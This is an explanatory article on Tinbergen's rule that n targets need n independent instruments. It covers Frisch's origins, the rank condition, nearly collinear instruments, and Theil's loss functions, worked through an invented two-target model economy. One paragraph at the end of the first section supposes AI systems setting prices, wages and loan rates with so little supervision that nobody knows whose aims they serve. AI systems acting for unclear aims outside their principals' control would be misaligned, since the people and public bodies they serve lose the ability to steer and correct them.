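# Tinbergen's targets-and-instruments rule: when an economy can be steered, and by whom

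## Targets, instruments and the model that links them

Tinbergen's rule is a result in the theory of economic policy, which studies how a government or central bank should set the quantities it controls (its instruments) to bring about the outcomes it wants (its targets). According to the rule, hitting any chosen values of *n* independent targets requires at least *n* independent instruments. A government that wants a particular rate of inflation and a particular level of employment needs two instruments that work in different ways. If it also wants to balance its payments with the rest of the world, it needs three. Jan Tinbergen (1903–1994), a Dutch economist who had started out in physics, set out the rule in a 1952 book. The idea behind it owes a good deal to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, with whom he shared the first Nobel Prize in economics in 1969.

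A target is an economic outcome for which a policymaker has a desired value. In the essay *Problems of planning economic policy*, first published in 1959, Tinbergen (1998) listed typical targets for short-term policy: full employment, balanced foreign payments, stable prices, an unchanged distribution of income, and investment equal to a certain percentage of national income. He acknowledged that such a list stands in for the real aim, the greatest possible welfare over time, which nobody knew how to compute.

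An instrument is a quantity that a decision-maker sets directly, such as a tax rate, the level of public spending or a central bank's interest rate. Tinbergen used the word "reform" for institutional changes, such as a change in the tax system or in the size of the public sector, and these do not count as instruments.

What separates a target from an instrument is who controls it. No central bank sets inflation, which is the sum of what a very large number of firms and shops do with their own prices. The bank sets the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow from it. When that rate goes up, loans become dearer, households and firms spend less, and sellers who face weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole chain comes down to one equation for next year's inflation, with both quantities in per cent:

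inflation = 5.5 − 0.5 × interest rate

The −0.5 is the multiplier, the amount by which a target changes when an instrument increases by one unit. Here, raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers inflation by half a point. The 5.5 is the combined effect on inflation of everything the bank does not control, such as the price of imported oil, the harvest and demand from abroad. Tinbergen called these influences "data", in the older sense of "things given". If more expensive oil adds a point to inflation, the 5.5 becomes 6.5 and the multiplier does not change.

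An economy with several targets and several instruments has a multiplier for each pair of instrument and target, and economists arrange these in a table called the multiplier matrix. Few of its entries are zero, because most instruments affect most targets. A higher interest rate lowers employment as well as inflation, and it usually pushes up the exchange rate, which affects exports. If each instrument affected only one target, a government could deal with its targets one at a time.

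Equations of this kind make up a model. Tinbergen's Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models* (1969), describes how an economist builds one. The economist lists the variables and then the equations that connect them, estimates the coefficients from observations, and tests the result. After testing, the economist may well have to revise the lists.

### Forecasting turned round

A forecaster who knows that the interest rate will be 3 per cent puts that number into the equation and gets inflation of 4 per cent. A central bank that wants inflation of 2 per cent puts in the 2 and solves for the interest rate, which comes out at 7 per cent. The equation is the same, but the unknown is now the interest rate instead of inflation. If the price of oil then adds its extra point to inflation, the bank has to solve again and gets 9 per cent.

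Tinbergen, writing in memory of Frisch, called the policy problem a "partial inversion" of the problem of explaining economic change. The inversion is only partial because a realistic model contains four kinds of variable, and two of them keep their roles. Tinbergen (1974), in *A sketch*, credited Frisch with the fourfold division, which looks like this when applied to the central bank:

| Kind of variable | Example | In a forecast | In a policy problem |
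|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Inflation | Unknown | Given |
| Instrument | The central bank's interest rate | Given | Unknown |
| Data (outside influences) | The price of imported oil | Given | Given |
| Other variables | The amount that firms borrow | Unknown | Unknown |

The "other" variables, which Tinbergen sometimes called irrelevant, are quantities that the model determines but for which the policymaker has no desired value. The central bank in the example may not care how much firms borrow, even though its interest rate affects prices partly through borrowing.

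Economists had used models to advise governments before anyone performed this inversion. In 1936 Tinbergen published the first model of a national economy based on statistical estimates, which covered the Netherlands in 22 equations and 31 variables. Cornelisse and van Dijk (2006), in *Jan Tinbergen (1903-1994)*, recount that it led him to recommend devaluing the guilder to reduce unemployment. He tested policies by entering a devaluation or a programme of public works as a change in the data and reading off the results. Dekker (2019), in *Entangled Economists*, a study of the letters between Tinbergen and Frisch, notes that such tests covered only a few scenarios.

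With one instrument and one target, trial and error works well enough. The central bank could test 4, 5 and 6 per cent before arriving at 7. With four or five of each, it becomes laborious because every change that brings one target nearer disturbs the others, and after many failures the adviser is still unsure whether any combination would hit them all. Solving the equations for the instruments either gives such a combination or shows that the government cannot hit all its targets with the instruments it has. Tinbergen's rule concerns the conditions under which the targets are out of reach in this way.

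### Frisch's memorandum and Tinbergen's books

In April 1949 the Sub-Commission on Employment and Economic Stability, a group of experts, met at Lake Success, New York, to consider how countries could maintain full employment. The United Nations' *Report of the Third Session of the Sub-Commission on Employment* (1949) reproduces a list of measures that governments could take when demand fell short: public works, larger pensions and benefits, subsidies, tax cuts, easier credit, and lower interest rates. The list did not show how much of each measure to use.

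Frisch, the Sub-Commission's second vice-chairman, had submitted a memorandum on price, wage, tax and subsidy policies as "instruments in maintaining optimal employment". He agreed with some points of the report but dissented from it as a whole. Dekker describes him as frustrated with a one-sided focus on inflation and wanting to treat the various policies together. He also had a moral motive. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, quotes his 1932 comment on the indignity of an economic system that regularly creates suffering "amidst a world of real abundance".

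In the memorandum, Frisch stopped treating policy quantities as fixed and instead solved for the values a policymaker would need to choose to bring growth or unemployment to a desired level. That autumn his institute in Oslo tested the approach in exercises called repercussion games. The University of Oslo's *Memoranda and others*, a catalogue of Frisch's working papers, records that participants wrote down the policy of an imaginary Labour, Conservative or Liberal government and then worked out its consequences. In January 1950 Frisch used these games to show how to keep assumptions, targets and instruments apart.

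Tinbergen faced the same problem in government. In 1945 he became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, which forecast the economy and advised ministers on it. Cornelisse and van Dijk describe a country with a depleted capital stock, severe inflationary pressure, low employment and an extreme shortage of foreign exchange. A measure that relieved one of these problems could easily worsen another. Raising employment, for example, required more imported raw materials and therefore more foreign exchange.

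Tinbergen took up Frisch's idea quickly. In *A Comparative Study of Two Decision Models* (1951), he compared Frisch's model with a simple Dutch one and praised Frisch's for drawing attention to the "inverted problems" of economic policy, in which a certain volume of employment is among the givens and tax rates or the exchange rate are among the unknowns. His book *On the Theory of Economic Policy* followed in 1952 and a sequel, *Economic Policy: Principles and Design*, in 1956. According to Dekker, Frisch made the theoretical breakthrough but left it in a memorandum that few people now acknowledge, while Tinbergen added practical examples and brought the idea to a wider audience.

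Frisch and Tinbergen disagreed about what the inverted model was for. Frisch wanted to find the best policy, the one that scored highest on a formula for society's preferences, and he hoped to obtain the formula by interviewing politicians with sophisticated techniques. Tinbergen had no objection in principle but thought the project untenable in the medium run. He preferred to take the targets as given and check whether a government could reach them all at once. His rule reflects that preference, since it addresses whether a government can reach its targets but not whether they are good or which to give up first.

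The Bureau's yearly publication illustrates how the theory worked in practice. As Tinbergen described it in his essay on planning, the forecast rested on explicit assumptions about world markets, population, productivity and planned government spending. A separate chapter estimated the effect of changing individual instruments: taxes, wages, rents, public expenditure and social insurance. A reader who disliked the forecast could combine these estimates to work out the effect of any package of measures. In the terms used here, the Bureau published a multiplier matrix and left others to choose the targets. It controlled none of the instruments itself and only advised the ministers, who often decided against its suggestions.

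### What the rule takes for granted

Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, call Tinbergen's result the "golden rule" and state it slightly differently. In their version, a policymaker can reach fixed targets if the number of independent instruments equals the number of independent targets. The equations then have exactly one solution. A government with more independent instruments than targets can also reach its targets, and has some choice about how. The instruments must be independent because two taxes that move every target in the same proportions count as only one.

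In either form, the rule is a mathematical statement about a system of equations. It applies to an actual economy only to the extent that the policymaker knows the model, steering the economy does not change how it works, and one policymaker controls all the instruments.

Knowing the model means knowing the multipliers. If the central bank in the example believes that its multiplier is −0.5 when it is really −0.25, then raising the interest rate from 3 to 7 per cent lowers inflation from 4 per cent to 3, and the bank misses its target by one point even though it did what its equation required. In his Nobel lecture, Tinbergen admitted that some models which fitted the past closely had broken down a few years later, and that quite a few business-cycle models had "forecast" turning points only after they had occurred. At the Planning Bureau, he and his colleagues eventually found it safer to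 ask industrialists about their investment plans than to predict investment with an equation. But he also reported that some models had correctly forecast two-thirds of turning points, which simple extrapolation of past movements can never do. An imperfect model may therefore still be a useful guide, but a policymaker who relies on one will not hit the targets as exactly as the rule assumes. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil listed uncertainty about the data and about the model among the difficulties in Tinbergen's theory.

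The rule assumes that the model's equations stay the same when people come to understand the policy. It does allow for ordinary responses, such as people borrowing less when interest rates rise, because the multiplier already includes them. But a trade union that expects the central bank to tolerate more inflation will ask for higher wages now, and a multiplier estimated from years when unions expected something else may then be wrong. Frisch saw this danger in the late 1930s, when he commented on Tinbergen's work for the League of Nations. He asked how far each estimated relationship had autonomy, by which he meant that it would survive a change in institutions or policy. A relationship without autonomy can fit past data perfectly and still give wrong predictions when a government acts on it.

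Tinbergen himself called the single policymaker a "fiction", though a useful one for most purposes. In the essay on planning, he wrote that a central government consists of a fairly large number of policymakers who do not always achieve the desirable unity of action. He added that it is sometimes useful to count trade unions, employers' associations and even big companies as policymakers too. For the rule, only the instruments that the policymaker controls matter, however many exist in the economy as a whole. Tinbergen listed the level of wages among the means of short-term policy, which was realistic in the Netherlands of 1950, where the government decided that autumn on a general rise of 5 per cent. Where unions and employers settle pay between themselves, wages are their instrument. A government with two targets that had counted on wages as its second instrument is then one short. And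 unlike a harvest or an oil price, wages are set by people with aims of their own.

Control can pass to others in the same way when AI systems set the instruments. Suppose these systems come to set a large share of an economy's prices, wages and loan rates, some for firms, some for public bodies, and some with so little supervision that nobody is sure whose aims they serve. Those prices, wages and rates would still be instruments, possibly more than any finance ministry has ever had. Who would then hold enough independent instruments to steer the economy, and towards whose targets?

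## The counting rule, and why independence matters as much as number

The number of instruments a government needs follows from a count of equations and unknowns. Take a model with 20 equations, which a forecaster solves for 20 unknowns, say 3 targets and 17 other variables. An adviser working in reverse is given the 3 targets, which leaves 17 unknowns. For 20 equations to have a single solution there must normally be 20 unknowns, so the adviser needs 3 more, and these must be instruments because nothing else is still open to choice. The 17 other variables are unknown in both problems, so the number of instruments must normally equal the number of targets. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) wrote that there must be as many equations as unknown instruments and unknown non-target variables together.

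Economists call the general version of the rule, at least as many instruments as targets, the order condition. *How econometric models help policy makers* (Don 2004), published by the planning bureau that Tinbergen once led, counts it among the theory's main contributions to practical policymaking. A minister can apply it without knowing the multipliers. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient. To guarantee that a government can hit its targets, Don adds a second requirement, the rank condition, which does depend on the multipliers.

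It is easiest to write down after eliminating the other variables, which leaves one equation for each target:

*y* = *Cx* + *b*

Here *y* is the list of targets, *x* is the list of instruments, and *b* is the list of outside influences, like the 5.5 in the central bank's inflation equation. The multiplier matrix *C* has a row for each target and a column for each instrument, so each column shows how one instrument affects all the targets.

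### A model economy

An economy with two targets and two instruments is enough to show what the columns have to do with it. The targets are total demand for goods and services, *X*, and the external balance, *B*, which is the money that comes into the country through trade and lending minus the money that leaves. The instruments are public spending, *g*, and the interest rate, *r*. All four are changes from the present situation, in percentage points for the interest rate and in per cent of national income for the rest. The numbers are invented:

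*X* = *g* − *r*

*B* = −0.3*g* + (0.3 + *k*)*r*

One unit of extra public spending raises demand by one unit. Residents spend 30 per cent of any additional demand on imports, so the external balance worsens by 0.3. Raising the interest rate by one unit lowers demand by one unit and imports by 0.3, which improves the balance by 0.3. The higher rate also attracts money from foreign lenders, who now earn more in the country. The size of that inflow is *k*, the response of capital flows, which is close to zero in a country that forbids most lending across its borders. Since imports depend only on total demand, the second equation simplifies to *B* = −0.3*X* + *kr*.

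The Canadian economist Robert Mundell made this kind of economy famous. In *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, Mundell (1962) considered a country that wants stability at home and balanced payments abroad but is unwilling to change its exchange rate or restrict trade. He asked which of the two policies should be used for which target, and assumed that they "can be used as independent instruments". Whether that assumption holds in the model economy depends entirely on *k*.

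Suppose the government wants to raise demand by 2 and improve the external balance by 1. It could start by raising public spending by 2. This meets the demand target, but the extra imports worsen the balance by 0.6, leaving it 1.6 short of its target. The government can close this gap by raising spending and the interest rate together. If both rise by one unit, their effects on demand and imports cancel out, but the higher interest rate draws in foreign money, which improves the balance by *k*. The government therefore needs 1.6/*k* such increases.

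With *k* = 0.5 this comes to 3.2 steps, so the interest rate goes up by 3.2 points and public spending by 5.2. With *k* = 0, a joint step achieves nothing.

### One solution, none or many

Each column of *C* can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with demand on the horizontal axis and the external balance on the vertical one. The arrow for public spending runs one unit to the right and 0.3 down. The arrow for the interest rate runs one unit to the left and 0.3 + *k* up. A policy adds some multiple of one arrow to some multiple of the other, and a negative multiple reverses the arrow's direction. The government can reach any point on the graph this way unless the two arrows lie along the same line, in which case it can only move back and forth on that line. This happens when *k* = 0, because the interest-rate arrow is then the spending arrow reversed.

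The same argument holds for any number of targets. With *n* targets, the sheet becomes an *n*-dimensional space, and the rank of *C* is the number of its columns that point in independent directions. If the rank is *n*, combinations of those columns fill the whole space. If it is lower, they fill only a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and the government cannot reach targets outside it. A policymaker can therefore reach every *y* exactly when the rank of *C* equals the number of targets, which is called the rank condition. Tinbergen's count follows because a matrix with *m* columns cannot have more than *m* independent ones. Having enough instruments does not guarantee that the rank condition holds, however, because they may be, as Acocella and colleagues put it, "sufficient in number but unable to generate separate effects".

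With two targets and two instruments, the determinant of *C* gives a quick test of independence. It is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, and it is zero only when the two columns lie on one line. In the model economy it is 1 × (0.3 + *k*) − (−1) × (−0.3), which is *k*.

When *k* = 0.5 there is exactly one solution, the 5.2 and 3.2 found above. When *k* = 0, the external balance always equals −0.3 times demand, so any policy that raises demand by 2 worsens the balance by 0.6. A government that wants an improvement of 1 has no solution, although it has two targets and two instruments. If it wanted a balance of −0.6 instead, it would have infinitely many solutions, because its targets would happen to lie on the line of reachable outcomes. Any policy that raises spending by 2 more than the interest rate would meet them, such as 2 and 0 or 12 and 10. Don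 describes the general case in the same terms, saying that when there are too few instruments, a solution exists only for targets within the reachable part of the space.

A government can also have many solutions because it has more instruments than it needs. Suppose the country in the model economy drops its objection to trade controls and introduces an import duty. Each point of duty improves the external balance by 0.5 and leaves demand unchanged. At *k* = 0.5, the government can hit both targets with any combination of interest-rate increase and duty that adds up to 3.2. It could leave the duty at zero and do as before. It could also leave the interest rate alone, set the duty at 3.2 and raise spending by only 2, which house-builders with large loans would probably prefer. At *k* = 0, only the duty can bring the external balance to its target, so it has to be 3.2. The three instruments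 have a rank of two, which still leaves the government free to raise spending and the interest rate together, but doing so changes neither demand nor the external balance.

The targets have to be independent as well. Tinbergen's *Four Alternative Policies to Restore Balance of Payments Equilibrium* (1952) covers an example, a group of countries that trade only with one another. One country's deficit is another's surplus, so the balances add up to zero. With three countries, fixing two balances also fixes the third. They therefore have only two independent balance targets, and no set of instruments can give all three a surplus at once.

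### When two instruments are almost one

According to the rank condition, *k* = 0.05 is as good as *k* = 0.5, because neither is zero. A finance minister would see a difference:

| Response of capital flows (*k*) | Required rise in public spending (% of national income) | Required rise in the interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 32 |
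| 0 | No solution | No solution |

At *k* = 0.05 the two arrows still lie on different lines, but the lines are less than 3 degrees apart, compared with 22 degrees at *k* = 0.5. Economists call such instruments nearly collinear. To move across the two lines, a government has to go a long way out along one and almost all the way back along the other. Here, to gain a small inflow of foreign money, it would raise public spending by a third of national income, which stimulates demand, and then raise the interest rate by 32 points, which removes nearly all of that demand. A state that previously spent 40 per cent of national income would nearly double in size.

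The solution is arithmetically correct but useless as advice. It is probably also wrong about the economy, because the equations assume that each unit of an instrument has the same effect as the last, which is reasonable only for small changes. Nobody has estimated what a 32-point increase does to a country's banks. According to Don, Tinbergen expected that the first solution would often break a technical, social or political limit, and that adviser and minister would then have to add the missing conditions and solve again. Don infers that when a solution breaks a technical limit, the model is incomplete or valid only locally. When a solution breaks a political limit, the fixed targets left out something the policymaker cared about.

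Near-collinearity also makes the required policy very sensitive to outside events and to errors in the multipliers. Suppose a bad harvest among the country's customers worsens the external balance by 0.1. To offset this without changing demand, the government must raise spending and the interest rate by 0.2 each if *k* is 0.5, and by 2 each if *k* is 0.05. Now suppose the government believes *k* is 0.05 and raises the interest rate by 32 points. If *k* is really 0.04, it will miss its external target by 0.32. When *k* is around 0.5, the same error of 0.01 causes a miss of only 0.03, because the government has raised the interest rate by only 3.2 points.

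For this reason, an economist who works with estimated multipliers will almost never find that the rank condition fails. Suppose foreign lenders do not respond to the interest rate, so the true *k* is zero. An estimate from a few decades of data will still be slightly off, perhaps 0.02 or −0.03, which makes the two instruments independent on paper. The recommended policy would be to raise the interest rate by 80 points if the estimate is 0.02, and to cut it by 53 if it is −0.03. Either move would affect the external balance only through imports. The size of the moves that ordinary targets require is a more useful check than the rank itself.

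Tinbergen made a related check in his 1952 book. Don recounts that Tinbergen took a small model in which the government steers production and the balance of payments with public spending and the exchange rate, and recalculated the best policy under different values of four coefficients, including the price elasticities of imports and exports (how strongly the quantities traded respond to prices). If the best policy changes little, the instruments affect the targets in clearly different ways.

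### Limits on instruments

Every instrument has limits. Taxes cannot exceed the income of those who pay them, a parliament will approve only so much spending, and in modern industrial countries it is almost impossible to cut nominal wages. The most discussed limit in monetary policy is the lower bound on interest rates. Savers can always hold banknotes, which pay no interest, so a central bank that pushes its rate far below zero will drive them into cash. The central banks that have set negative rates have kept them close to zero.

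Suppose the interest rate in the model economy is 3 per cent, and foreign investors, frightened by events elsewhere, move in money equal to 2 per cent of national income. The inflow would force the central bank to keep buying foreign currency at the fixed exchange rate, so the government wants to return both targets to their previous levels. With *k* = 0.5, it would need to cut the interest rate by 4 points, to discourage the investors, and public spending by 4, to keep demand steady. But the interest rate can fall by only 3 points before it reaches zero.

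At that point the interest rate becomes a fixed number instead of an instrument, and its effect belongs in *b* with the harvest and the oil price. The government has only public spending left to hit two targets. If it cuts spending by 3, demand is on target but the external balance remains 0.5 too high. If it cuts spending by only 1.3, the additional imports bring the balance down to its target, but demand is 1.7 too high. To hit both, it needs another instrument, such as lending the surplus 0.5 abroad itself.

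Limits on instruments bind sooner when the instruments are nearly collinear. Suppose that public spending can rise or fall by at most 6 per cent of national income, and that the interest rate can fall by up to 3 points or rise by up to 7. Without these limits, the government could reach any combination of demand and balance if *k* is not zero. With them, it can reach only the points inside a parallelogram whose area is the determinant times the product of the two ranges, or *k* × 12 × 10. The area is 60 at *k* = 0.5, 6 at *k* = 0.05 and zero at *k* = 0, where the parallelogram becomes a line segment. At *k* = 0.5 the government can still achieve the original aim of raising demand by 2 and the balance by 1. At *k* = 0.05, if it raises demand by 2, it cannot get the balance any higher than −0.4. When instruments have limits, there is therefore no sharp line between having two and having one,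 because the reachable area shrinks steadily as the instruments become more alike.

Limits on instruments can do harm even when the targets can still be reached. In *Four Alternative Policies*, Tinbergen let each country set a separate duty on imports from each of the others. With three countries, that makes six duties for two independent targets, so he could choose among many combinations, and he looked for the one that best served the group's welfare. In the solution, a duty on trade in one direction between two countries was always matched by an equal negative duty, or subsidy, in the other direction. Payments balanced and the total volume of trade did not shrink. Tinbergen very much doubted that governments would subsidise imports for this purpose, so he solved the problem again without negative duties. In the case he worked out, this left three of the six duties in use. Payments still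 balanced, but the countries lost trade. He had built the example for teaching, with countries of nearly equal size and fixed total production, so its numbers do not apply to any real group of countries. The example still shows that instruments beyond the necessary number are useful because they let a government avoid more harmful ways of reaching its targets.

### Fiscal and monetary policy

In the model economy, two instruments merge when *k* is zero. At a 1982 conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the American economist James Tobin argued that the two main instruments of real governments have merged in this way for the two targets that matter most to them. He was replying to a paper by Alan Blinder on coordinating monetary and fiscal policy. Blinder later recalled, in *Panel on The Interaction of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, that the big issue of the day was the clash between tight money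 and loose budgets.

Blinder initially reasoned that a government seemed to have enough instruments for any reasonable list of targets, since it can adjust many particular taxes and subsidies as well as the overall levels of spending and taxation. He then retreated from this view, partly because he suspected that every new tool brings a new goal with it. Tobin (1982) was pessimistic for a different reason. He held that the effects of fiscal and monetary instruments on unemployment and inflation are too similar ("virtually collinear") for the number of instruments to matter.

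The reason is that nearly all of them work by changing total demand. Suppose one unit of extra demand lowers unemployment by 0.5 points and raises inflation by 0.3 (again invented numbers). A tax cut, a public works programme or an interest rate cut that adds 2 units of demand then lowers unemployment by 1 point and raises inflation by 0.6. Every such instrument has a column in the same proportion, −0.5 to 0.3. A government with ten of these instruments has ten columns but a rank of one, so it cannot use them to lower unemployment and inflation at the same time.

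Tobin returned to the point in his 1989 Utrecht lecture in Tinbergen's honour. In *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, Tobin (1990) allowed one exception, the effect of the two policies on exchange rates, which he considered small and temporary. A higher interest rate tends to strengthen the currency and so make imports cheaper, which a tax increase does not do in the same way. He also stressed that the mix of the two policies affects how national output is divided between investment and consumption. A government that cuts taxes and raises interest rates can reach the same total demand as one that does the opposite, but its citizens will consume more and its firms will invest less.

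So the same two instruments count as one when the targets are unemployment and inflation, but as two when the targets are total demand and investment. Whether a set of instruments is independent depends on the set of targets. Tobin's view is therefore consistent with Mundell's assumption, because Mundell's second target was the external balance, which the interest rate affects separately through capital flows.

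William Poole, another economist at the 1982 conference, argued in *Discussion* (Poole, 1982) that "the government has too many objectives rather than too few instruments". Under the rank condition, too many objectives and too few instruments describe the same situation and differ only in the remedy they imply. Shortening the list of objectives does little to solve Tobin's problem unless the government is prepared to drop unemployment or inflation from it.

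Poole made a stronger point when he argued that in the long run monetary policy affects mainly nominal magnitudes, such as the price level, while fiscal policy affects real ones, such as investment and growth. If so, the two columns point in clearly different directions, and a government that is patient enough does have two instruments. Poole agreed that this separation applies to the long run and that the short run needs its own discussion, although he had grave doubts that governments could successfully steer the economy over the short run at all. Tobin's claim was about managing demand from year to year. Both can be right, because the multipliers for next year and for the next decade form different matrices, which may have different ranks.

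An instrument that changes prices by some route other than demand would help with Tobin's problem. The Dutch government had one in 1950, when it set the general level of wages. Lower wages reduce firms' costs, so prices can rise more slowly at the same level of demand.

### Tracing the routes

Looking for a separate route in this way is a general method. One can draw a model as a diagram, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. *Controllability and the theory of economic policy* (1990) shows how to read the rank condition off such a diagram. Each target must have a path of arrows leading to it from its own instrument, and no two of these paths may share a variable. If such paths exist, the instruments are independent for nearly all values of the multipliers; otherwise, they are dependent for all values.

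In the model economy, an arrow runs from public spending to the first target, demand. The interest rate reaches the second target, the external balance, through capital flows. These two paths share no points. If foreign lenders stop responding to the interest rate, its arrow to capital flows disappears, and every remaining route to the external balance runs through demand, where the first path ends. Two separate paths are then impossible, so the rank drops to one. Tobin's economy has the same structure, because every route to unemployment and inflation passes through demand. Control over wages opens a route that bypasses demand.

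The method also finds shortages that a simple count misses. Suppose a government has four targets and four instruments. Three of the instruments are taxes that affect only employment and inflation. The fourth is the exchange rate, the only instrument that affects the external balance and the incomes of farmers, who export most of what they grow. The order condition is satisfied, but two of the paths would have to start at the exchange rate. The government can set either the external balance or farmers' incomes, but not both, and it has one more tax than it needs.

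The diagram requires no estimates, only a judgement about which variables affect which. This is a considerable advantage in a model with hundreds of equations, but the diagram has to show the original equations, not the multiplier matrix. At *k* = 0 all four multipliers in the model economy are still nonzero, so a diagram with four arrows straight from instruments to targets would contain two separate paths and wrongly suggest that the instruments are independent. It would not show that the −0.3 and the 0.3 both come from the same habit of buying imports.

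Effects can also cancel by coincidence. If the government bought part of its supplies directly from abroad, these purchases might happen to worsen the external balance by as much per unit of spending as each point on the interest rate improves it by attracting foreign lending. A joint step would then again achieve nothing, although the paths on the diagram remain separate. The diagram also looks the same for *k* = 0.05 as for *k* = 0.5. The government can use it to prove that a set of instruments is inadequate, but still has to estimate the multipliers for evidence that an adequate set is also usable.

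The matching problem is harder for systems that develop over several periods. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) reported that no complete test of this kind was known for whether a chosen set of targets in such a system can be steered, apart from special cases like networks with symmetric dynamics. Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi (2025) supplied one for a simple subclass of Christmas trees, a type of branching network, in *Finding Conditions for Target Controllability under Christmas Trees*.

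## What to do when instruments are too few or their effects uncertain

A government that cannot hit all its targets still has to set its instruments somewhere, and Tinbergen's rule does not determine where. Henri Theil worked out an answer. Theil (1956), in *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, an article with the same title as Tinbergen's book, called Tinbergen's analysis clear, simple and well suited to further development. Acocella and colleagues list four difficulties he saw in it. Policymakers are unsure of the data, such as next year's harvest, and of the model. Other decision-makers control some of the variables, and it is unclear where the target values should come from. With fixed targets, a 1.9 per cent rise in demand counts as a failure in the same way as a 5 per cent fall, though a minister who asked for 2 per cent would hardly regard 1.9 as a disaster.

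### From fixed to flexible targets

Theil made the targets flexible. The policymaker still has a desired value for each target but accepts that outcomes may miss it, and uses a loss function to measure how bad the misses are. The usual loss function squares each miss, multiplies it by a weight for the importance of that target, and adds the results. The policymaker then chooses the instrument settings with the lowest loss. Squaring makes a miss of 2 four times as bad as a miss of 1, so two moderate misses are usually better than one large one.

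In the model economy of the previous section, with *k* = 0.5, the government wanted to raise demand by 2 and improve the external balance by 1. Suppose parliament now refuses any change in public spending. Only the interest rate is left, so *X* = −*r* and *B* = 0.8*r*. With equal weights the loss is

*L* = (*X* − 2)² + (*B* − 1)² = 1.64*r*² + 2.4*r* + 5

The loss is lowest, at 4.12, when *r* = −0.73. Demand then rises by 0.73 and the external balance worsens by 0.59. The loss would be 5 if the government did nothing, so even the best interest-rate policy helps only a little, because the interest rate moves the two targets in opposite directions and the government wants both to rise. Public spending would work better as the only instrument. Raising it by 1.56 would reduce the loss to 2.35.

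On the graph of demand and external balance, the interest rate can move the economy only along a line. The best policy moves it to the point on that line nearest to the desired outcome, and such a point always exists. If the line runs through the desired outcome, the loss is zero and the solution is the same as Tinbergen's. The method also works at *k* = 0, where the government has two instruments that act as one. The nearest point there is a demand increase of 1.56 with a balance of −0.47, and any policy that raises spending by 1.56 more than it raises the interest rate reaches it.

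A government with enough independent instruments can hit every target, so it does not need to weight them. With too few instruments, even the direction of policy can depend on the weights. In the example, the interest rate should fall by 0.73 points if both targets count equally, stay the same if the external balance counts 2.5 times as much as demand, and rise by 0.34 points if it counts four times as much. Three economists who agree on every number in the model but weight the targets differently could therefore recommend a cut, no change and an increase.

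Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, compared the policymaker to a consumer who buys the best combination of goods that a budget allows. The policymaker's preference function corresponds to the consumer's tastes, and the model corresponds to the budget. If the preference function is quadratic and the model is linear, the best setting of each instrument is a linear function of the outside influences. Theil called these formulas optimal reaction functions. In the example, each unit of extra demand from abroad raises the best interest rate by 0.61 points, and each unit by which outside influences improve the external balance lowers it by 0.49.

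### Instruments that are costly to move

So far the loss function contains only targets and puts no penalty on moving the instruments. But governments care how far they move them, because ministries cannot double their building programmes one year and halve them the next, and borrowers who planned for one interest rate may go bankrupt at another. Theil therefore included the instruments in the loss function too. In Theil's planning example in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the decision-maker minimises a weighted sum of squared changes in the savings ratio from one period to the next and squared gaps between actual and desired growth in consumption per head.

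Central banks behave as if changes in their interest rates were undesirable in themselves. Svensson (1999), in *Price Stability as a Target for Monetary Policy*, reported considerable agreement that a central bank's loss function should contain the squared gap between inflation and its target, and a weighted squared gap between output and what the economy can sustainably produce. He added that central banks also seem to smooth their interest rates, which can be represented by adding a third term for the squared change in the rate.

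Even a very small cost of this kind changes the advice for nearly collinear instruments. Suppose the government in the model economy can use both instruments again, but adds 0.01 × (*g*² + *r*²) to its loss. The best policies are then as follows:

| Response of capital flows (*k*) | Exact solution (*g*, *r*) | Best policy with instrument costs (*g*, *r*) | Resulting demand | Resulting external balance |
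|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2, 3.2 | 4.7, 2.8 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 34, 32 | 4.1, 2.6 | 1.56 | −0.34 |
| 0 | None | 0.8, −0.8 | 1.55 | −0.47 |

At *k* = 0.5 the cost makes little difference. At *k* = 0.05 the government gives up on its external target and lets the balance worsen by 0.34, instead of raising the interest rate by 32 points. The exact solution would cost 21.8, far more than the 5 for doing nothing. At *k* = 0 infinitely many policies are equally good for the targets, and the cost determines which one is chosen. The outcomes at 0.05 and 0 are nearly the same, which is fitting because nobody could tell such values of *k* apart in real data.

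An instrument with a preferred value is partly a target. With costs on both instruments, the government has four desired values and two instruments, and it will normally miss all four by a little. Acocella and colleagues also point out that the cost term may be needed partly because the loss function is misspecified. A government that dislikes a 32-point rise because of the bankruptcies it would cause has a target that it forgot to list. (Instrument costs have a different significance when rivals hold the instruments.)

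### Uncertainty that a policymaker can ignore

Most of what moves an economy from one year to the next is outside the government's control, and forecasts of it are often wrong. Under some conditions this does not affect what the government should do. Take a single target with a desired value of 2 and an instrument *x* with a multiplier of exactly 1, so that the outcome is *x* + *u*. The outside influence *u* is unknown in advance, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The expected loss is

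E(2 − *x* − *u*)² = (2 − *x*)² + σ²

The choice of *x* does not affect σ², so the best choice is *x* = 2, the same as if *u* were certain to be zero. This result, called certainty equivalence, lets the policymaker replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and proceed as if nothing were uncertain. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, credits it to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1958. It requires a quadratic loss, a linear model, and uncertainty that only adds to the outcome and does not depend on how far the policymaker moves the instruments.

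Don considers these conditions unlikely to hold in macroeconomics. Policymakers usually find a setback harder to deal with than a windfall of the same size, so a loss function that treats the two alike is wrong. In the example, suppose *u* is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortfall counts four times as much as an overshoot. The best policy is then to aim at 2.6 instead of 2. The policymaker accepts overshooting on average to reduce the possible shortfall.

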